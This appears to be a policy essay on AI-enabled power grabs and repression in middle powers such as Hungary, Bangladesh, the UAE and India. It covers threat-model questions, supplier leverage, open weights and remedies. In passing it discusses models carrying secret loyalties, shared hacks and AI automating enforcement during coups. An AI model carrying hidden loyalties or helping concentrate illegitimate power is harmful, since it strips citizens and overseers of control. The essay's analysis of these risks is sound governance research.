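In October parliament removed the restrictions on depicting homosexuality from the child protection law, according to Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026). The ban on Pride refers to that law, so the ban probably now has little to apply to. There is no report that parliament has repealed the facial recognition amendment. If it still stands, Hungarian police can use the software on anyone who attends a protest that a later government bans for a different reason. Tisza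 has a two-thirds majority, as Fidesz did, so it could repeal the amendment or add new powers in a day.

Bangladesh's interim government, under the economist Muhammad Yunus, also relaxed some controls and imposed others. In May 2025 it replaced the cyber law with a milder one, dropped many pending cases and recognised internet access as a right. Bangladesh improved more than any other country in Freedom House's 2025 survey of internet freedom. But in May the interim government also used an anti-terrorism law to ban all activities of Hasina's party, the Awami League, including those online, and officials sought to have its social media pages blocked. There was a serious case for acting against leaders who had overseen mass killings, but the ban also silenced supporters who had done nothing wrong and kept the party out of the next election.

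The monitoring centre and its recordings also outlasted Hasina. In one recording, from July 2024, she authorises the security forces to use lethal weapons against protesters. A source told the BBC that the centre had recorded the call. Prosecutors used it at her trial, and in November 2025 the court sentenced her to death in her absence. The interim government then approved an ordinance to forbid internet shutdowns and replace the centre with a new body. Ordinances lapse unless parliament adopts them, so the decision passed to the BNP, which won the February 2026 election and whose leaders Hasina's government had watched for years.

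## How threat models should treat counterweight states

Hungary's facial recognition powers and Bangladesh's monitoring centre outlasted the leaders who relied on them. A threat model for any state therefore has to cover what its next government could do, as well as what the present one has done. For a counterweight state, it also has to include how much a power grab there would matter to the rest of the world, which writers on AI disagree widely about.

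### Would more AI powers make the world safer?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues for stronger middle powers in a newsletter for Forethought. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field, and fears that the United States could then dominate the world. If its political system later failed, the failure would be global. Having several strong countries would remove this single point of failure. Davidson adds that many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one, and that they would have an interest in keeping the United States democratic because they would expect a democratic America to be a better ally.

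He doubts that middle powers could build frontier models, the most advanced of their time. He would rather they secured access to American ones by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and being ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refused. The drawbacks he lists include war, reckless races and the difficulty of controlling bioweapons, but not a power grab inside a middle power. This omission does limited harm to his plan, which is meant for liberal democracies such as Britain and Japan. It would matter much more if someone applied the argument to Saudi Arabia, whose rise might help prevent American domination but would not add a democracy.

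The opposing view is that each new AI power is another place where someone could seize or keep power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could concentrate power within countries as well as between them, making non-democratic regimes more stable and turning some democracies authoritarian. The recent history of middle powers supports this concern. In *Why middle-powers will not save the international "rules based order"*, Desrosiers and Cheeseman count nine middle powers that were authoritarian or in severe democratic decline in 2000 and fifteen in 2023, about a third of the total. These governments keep ties with rival blocs so that no single patron can press them too hard, which Desrosiers and Cheeseman argue is meant to protect the regime. Acting as a counterweight can therefore help an incumbent stay in power.

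People who study catastrophic risk often set counterweight states aside because they are far from the AI frontier. The best reason for this, which Hadshar gives, is that no government today, not even the most powerful, makes all the important decisions in the world, so seizing one government does not amount to extreme concentration of power. A coup in Abu Dhabi would not give the plotters control over everyone else, whereas Davidson and colleagues think a coup in the leading AI country, currently the United States and possibly China later, eventually could.

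This argument is convincing about world domination but much less so about power grabs in general, because a ruler can depend on fewer people without having the best AI. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that states other than the two leaders can get strategically sufficient AI without building frontier models. Ukraine is far from the frontier, yet more than 200 of its companies help make AI-powered drones, and in April 2026 its army captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines. Späth also describes an American test in which a targeting team of 20 people, using the Pentagon's Maven software, matched the work of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A cut of that size would remove 99 percent of the posts in which an officer might refuse an order. Späth's source for the test dates from 2024, so matching the result probably wouldn't take the best models of 2026.

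The remaining position is that entrenchment with today's tools matters now and makes something worse possible later. The Freedom House researchers writing in Just Security worry about censorship and surveillance that don't require superintelligence. These could get worse because, as Davidson and colleagues argue, governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let them use those powers, perhaps only against opponents. A vague law and a database that links citizens' records may do little harm while 50 officials administer them, but a great deal once software can check everyone.

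Two articles in the Journal of Democracy give good reasons to doubt that surveillance AI makes a ruler safe today. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) points out that the people who enforce a regime's orders can still shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a trade-off between missing opponents and flagging innocent people. Suppose a program searches a city of 10 million for 1,000 organisers, finds 99 percent of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other people. It will flag 990 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people. Arresting them all would create new enemies, but setting a higher threshold for flagging people would miss more organisers. Disobedience would be less of a problem if machines did the enforcing too, so a threat model should pay particular attention to any state that starts to automate arrests or crowd control.

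### Who writes about domestic abuse

Most of the 2025 and 2026 literature on middle powers does not cover what their governments might do to their own citizens. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, or hedging among suppliers. It praises the UAE for aligning from a position of strength and calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The drawbacks of alignment it lists all affect the state, such as having less freedom to act abroad.

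Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) focuses on how to keep dependence from becoming subordination. The open questions in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* include how middle powers can guarantee access to AI and support citizens who lose income. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, observes that debates on sovereignty rarely address shared catastrophic risks, but it does not mention repression. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Mulani (2026) rates 12 countries and blocs on their control over AI and their resilience to shocks, and classes Saudi Arabia and the UAE as "partially sovereign", ahead of Britain and the European Union. Such a rating does not distinguish control by a ruling family from control by an elected parliament.

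The exceptions come mainly from people who study democracy. They include Freedom House, Desrosiers and Cheeseman, and Chhimpa, who warns that national AI projects create domestic dependencies that citizens find harder to challenge than foreign ones. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta 2026) is mostly about foreign suppliers, but Gupta notes that a government can use systems built for welfare payments for internal security. Writers on power concentration discuss domestic power grabs at length, but they focus on the frontier, and Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people who work on the AI-driven kind. Few people in either field have studied power grabs carried out with bought or borrowed AI in middle powers.

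### Ten states or one

A simple calculation shows how much the choice between the first two positions matters. Suppose that each state with powerful AI has a 2 percent chance of a power grab each year, independently of the others. With ten such states, the chance of at least one power grab in a given year is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Over ten years, the chance is about 87 percent with ten states and 18 percent with one.

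The 2 percent figure is illustrative, but it is close to the historical rate of successful coups. Davidson and colleagues cite more than 200 between 1950 and 2010, when there were roughly 140 independent countries on average. That is a little over 2 percent per country per year. Coups have since become less common.

The same assumptions can also support having more AI powers. If one state ruled everyone, the chance that a usurper would take control of everyone in a given year would be 2 percent. If ten states each governed a tenth of the world, the chance that all ten would fall in the same year would be about one in 100 quadrillion, though the average share of people who came under a usurper each year would still be 2 percent. Dividing power among ten states therefore makes a local disaster more likely and a global one much less likely. A global disaster would leave no country to flee to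 and no foreign press to report on it, which is a good reason to consider it more than ten times as bad as the capture of one of the ten states.

But power grabs would probably not be independent. Several states may run the same model, so one secret loyalty or one hack could affect them all. Plotters in one country can also copy a method that worked in another. The table shows what happens if each state's risk stays at about 2 percent but some or all of it comes from a shared cause that affects every state at once.

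| Source of the risk | Chance of at least one power grab | Chance of ten at once |
|---|---|---|
| Separate in each state | 18% | Almost zero |
| Half separate, half shared | 10% | 1% |
| Entirely shared | 2% | 2% |

Ten states that rent the same model from the same company would be closer to the bottom row than the top, and would offer much less protection against a global disaster than ten independent states. A coup in one country could also make coups elsewhere less likely, if it alarmed the country's neighbours into strengthening their own safeguards.

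States don't face equal risks either. Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Suppose that eight of the ten states have a yearly risk of 0.2 percent and the other two have 9.2 percent. The average is still 2 percent and the chance of at least one power grab is still about 19 percent, but nearly all of it comes from two countries. Adding a ninth stable democracy would barely change the total, while adding a third fragile state would raise it by about 7 points. In a monarchy like the UAE, the public has little power left to lose, so a 2 percent chance of a power grab means something different. AI could take away the chance that the ruling families' power there will one day end.

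The harm and its reach would differ even more. India has more than a hundred times as many people as the UAE. If a power grab in a frontier country really could spread to all 8 billion people, a 0.1 percent yearly chance of one would put an average of 8 million people a year under a usurper. A 2 percent yearly chance in a country of 10 million, with no effect beyond its borders, would put an average of 200,000 people a year under one. The risk at the frontier would be 40 times as serious, even though a power grab there would be 20 times less likely.

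Middle powers can also harm people abroad, though on a smaller scale. Turkey exports armed drones. *The Rise of Authoritarian Middle Powers* (Desrosiers and Cheeseman, 2026) reports accusations that the UAE prolonged the war in Sudan by arming and funding the Rapid Support Forces. It also says that such governments pursue their critics across borders.

### What a supplier could stop

Nearly every counterweight state depends on foreign chips, cloud services or models, so outsiders might restrain a regime by withholding them. Suppliers have shown that they can interrupt even a military operation. Gupta recounts that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service in the area. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its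 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. According to legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), no government had previously enforced export controls on access to a running model.

To stop a power grab, though, a supplier would have to notice it, want to stop it and still have something to withhold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American controls on chip exports assume that someone can check what buyers do with the chips and detect resale through third countries, but the controls provide no way to do either. A cloud company can see more of what its customers do than a chipmaker can, and a company that runs the model can see the most.

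A supplier's willingness to stop a power grab depends heavily on its own government, and the conditions that governments attach to AI mostly concern other countries' loyalty. Mulani proposes that Washington authorise chip exports according to membership of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance for AI supply chains. In a draft letter that Brookings describes from a Reuters report, the State Department tells partner countries that they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Neither condition depends on how a government treats its opponents. Chinese law requires Chinese companies to cooperate with the state's security services. A ruler who remains useful to Washington or Beijing would have little to fear from either government.

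Foreign leverage could even help a plotter. Gupta describes a "soft kill switch", with which a supplier's home government could slow a service or quietly substitute an older model while the company denied it. In a struggle between two factions, a foreign government could use it against the side it disliked.

How much a supplier can still withhold depends on what it has sold. It can cut off access to a rented model within minutes, but chips that a government already owns will work for years. Face-matching software needs few chips and no frontier model. Suppliers therefore have the most leverage over advanced planning and hacking, and the least over the surveillance that police use every day.

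A refusal also achieves little if another company will do the job. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI stepped in within hours. Anthropic could at least turn to American courts, one of which granted it a preliminary injunction. Repressive governments can switch suppliers too, as Pakistan did. The record so far suggests that when regimes depend on foreign companies, those companies have supplied them more often than restrained them.

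The main remedy in the middle-power literature would weaken that restraint further. Davidson wants middle powers to obtain guaranteed access to frontier AI, and even suggests "kill switches" with which they could disable American data centres if Washington broke the deal. Gupta wants contracts that forbid suppliers to withdraw unilaterally during a conflict. These guarantees would protect a president who had just closed parliament as much as an elected government that was being bullied. To prevent this, the guarantee could lapse if a government cancelled an election or defied its highest court. Chatham House already advises countries to specify when a supplier may suspend an agreement, so this condition could be included in those terms. It would be hard, however, to find a judge whom both sides trusted to decide whether the condition had been met.

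### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. The developer cannot see what users ask the model and cannot switch it off. A government can also retrain it to comply with requests it originally refused.

Open weights greatly weaken suppliers' control. Späth finds that open models have consistently come close to frontier performance within months, and Brookings recommends keeping them as a fallback in case a supplier cuts off access. This fallback would work equally well for a democracy under foreign pressure and a dictator under sanctions.

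Hardware still offers some control. Anyone who wants to run AI at scale relies on a few companies for chips and data centres, according to a 2026 map of power-concentration research on the forum LessWrong. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that Beijing could also restrict its companies' future releases, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. But no government can recall a model that others have already copied, so a regime that finds today's open models good enough for searching messages can keep using them indefinitely.

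Publishing weights also helps the regime's opponents. Journalists and activists can run a model that no ministry monitors, and researchers can test whether a national model inherited another country's censorship. A ban on open weights would take these benefits away from citizens, while a determined government could probably still obtain a copy.

### Six questions for any state

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should explain why the mechanisms for correcting it would fail. An assessment of a particular state can look at those mechanisms directly. Six questions cover most of what the evidence suggests is important:

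- **Capability.** What AI can the government use now, and how much of it would keep working if foreigners withdrew?
- **Security forces.** Does one person or family command the police, the army and the intelligence services?
- **Courts and elections.** Have judges or voters recently stopped the executive from doing something it wanted?
- **Plural suppliers.** Could any one company, or the person who controls it, deliver the government's security systems alone?
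- **Auditability.** Can someone whom the executive cannot dismiss inspect the systems and publish the results?
- **Exit.** Has an incumbent lost power and actually left?

The table applies them to the UAE and India, and then to the two leading powers.

| | UAE | India | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Large plans, mostly American technology | Moderate, on foreign chips | Highest | High, with its own models |
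| Security forces | Ruling families | Divided between centre and states | President commands the army, states and cities run most police | Communist Party |
| Courts and elections | No effective check | Working, but courts are slow | Working, under strain | No effective check |
| Plural suppliers | G42 dominates at home | Many | Several, under government pressure | Many, all bound to cooperate |
| Auditability | Almost none | Partial | Partial, with secret military uses | Only of published models |
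| Exit | Only through relatives | Yes, by election | Yes, by election | Only through party elites |

Threat models should not add the answers into a single score, because a high mark for courts does not offset high capability. Capability mainly determines how far a power grab could reach. The other answers help show how likely one is and how long it would last.

In the UAE, a researcher should watch whether the security agencies get access to the new campus, and whether anyone outside the ruling families can find out. India has far stronger checks and depends more on foreigners. Gupta reports that 90 percent of India's AI computing runs on American servers. The most worrying problem there is that courts act much more slowly than automatic blocking.

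The United States has working elections, and a defeated president left office in 2021, though only after trying to overturn the result. Levitsky and Way argue in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (2026) that the country has since slid into a modest and reversible form of authoritarianism. Vesteinsson reports that it scored 73 out of 100 for internet freedom in 2026, and that police in Tennessee jailed a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for the government to review frontier models before release, and other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. There are good security reasons for this, but it could give a few officials the kind of exclusive access that theorists of AI-enabled coups fear.

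The United States and China both pose a more serious catastrophic risk than either counterweight state, the United States because a usurper there could reach so far and China because so little inside the country could stop one. China already combines advanced AI with a ruling party that voters cannot remove, so any further entrenchment would start from a high level. But residents of the UAE are far less likely than residents of the United States to be able to remove their rulers in the next ten years.

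The answers also need dates, because they can change quickly. The answers for India changed within months in 2026, when its three-hour rule took effect, and those for Hungary changed with one election. An assessment should be revised whenever a government passes a new surveillance law, buys a major system or loses an election.

### Two objections

One objection to scrutinizing counterweight states is that it draws attention away from the leading powers. American companies and officials have an interest in portraying sovereign AI as dangerous, because the alternative is to buy from them. Mulani says that the United States and China both offer "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty", which keeps partners dependent, and recommends that Washington make its own version more attractive. A threat model that covered Abu Dhabi and Delhi but left out Washington would serve that strategy. Applying the same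 six questions to every state prevents the most obvious bias, and in this case it puts the United States and China at the top.

The objection is stronger when applied to researchers' time. If only a few dozen people work on AI-driven power concentration, studying Kyrgyzstan leaves them less time for the companies and governments at the frontier. Most of them should probably keep working on the frontier. But Freedom House, Amnesty and many local organisations already study repression in middle powers, and they could add the six questions to their work with little extra effort. This would also help the frontier researchers, because middle powers provide real cases of governments automating jobs in which people used to refuse orders.

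The other objection is that this approach treats poorer countries' legitimate aims as threats. Brookings (2026), in an earlier report on AI sovereignty, accepts that many of those aims are valid and that others may be counterproductive. The Stanford memo finds that countries mostly want to manage their dependence and get AI suited to local needs, and that their most immediate worries include the loss of informal jobs. Funding a translation model for a neglected language would not count against a government under any of the six questions.

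Some forms of technological sovereignty would benefit citizens. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper about rights in the European Union, argues that people's rights depend on whether public institutions can audit AI systems, change suppliers and keep essential services running during a disruption. A country that rents everything on a foreign company's terms can do little of this. More public capacity would therefore help, as long as courts and parliaments get some of it too.

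Poor countries could still do badly just because they can't afford auditors and specialised regulators. The questions therefore cover what judges and voters have done, not how many oversight bodies exist. Kenya is much poorer than the UAE, but its courts intervened in a case over Huduma Namba, the national digital identity scheme. Gupta credits them with the principle that the state needs parliament's approval before it reuses welfare data for security.

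### Comparing the remedies

Export conditions are the main remedy available to outsiders. They work best before delivery, when the buyer needs many advanced chips and has no other supplier. They work poorly for cameras, open models and equipment already delivered. Harsh conditions may also push a government towards the other bloc, and some governments already have ties to both. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the Pax Silica declaration and also joined the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026. Conditions about domestic repression would be more credible if exporters published them in advance and applied them to friendly governments too, but exporters have strong commercial and military reasons not to.

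Audits can reveal what a buyer cannot see, especially secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues would ideally let auditors see even the code used to train a model. An audit helps a government that fears its supplier, or a parliament that fears its president. It does little when a ruler openly orders the police to track critics, because the audit would find a system working as intended. Just Security recommends human rights assessments that consider how officials will use a system and include comments from the people it affects. Chhimpa's proposed boards, which could reject a use, would probably work better in Brazil than in the UAE, because in Brazil they could take a ministry to court.

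Procurement rules are cheaper and already familiar. Chatham House recommends that governments require systems from different suppliers to work together, so that no foreign company can lock them in. Davidson and colleagues also want several suppliers, so that no single company can build secret loyalties into all of an army's AI systems. But interchangeable suppliers make it easier for a ruler to replace one that refuses an unlawful order, as the Pentagon replaced Anthropic.

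Suppose three companies each have a 50 percent chance of refusing to help a ruler, and decide independently. If any one of them can do the whole job, the ruler is blocked only if all three refuse, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. If the job needs all three, a single refusal blocks the ruler, which happens 87.5 percent of the time. Having several suppliers is therefore good protection against a plot by one of them, but it restrains a ruler only if each supplier controls something the others can't replace. For example, an army could buy its drones from one company and the system that authorises their use from another. But either company could then paralyse the army, which is what governments seeking sovereignty want to avoid.

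Domestic oversight is the most effective check where it exists, because only courts, legislatures and voters can remove the person giving the orders. According to the LessWrong map, democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the many people whose consent a plotter needs, whereas autocrats set rival forces against one another. Both methods depend on a coup requiring many people. One way to preserve the democratic safeguards is to require several officials from different institutions to approve any consequential use of military or police AI. In a monarchy where all those officials belonged to the ruling family, this rule would protect the ruler from an ambitious brother but would not protect the public.

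These differences suggest an order of priority. India and Brazil can put most of the safeguards in place themselves, starting with quick court review of automated orders and parliamentary approval before the police reuse welfare data. Outsiders can help by sharing auditing methods and not demanding secrecy in contracts. In the United States, Congress and the courts have to set safeguards for much more powerful systems, and other countries have good reason to press for published rules on how the government uses them. In a state without independent institutions, conditions on supply are almost the only remedy, and their value falls with every delivery. The UAE's campus is mostly unfinished, so American officials could still attach conditions to a large share of its chips.
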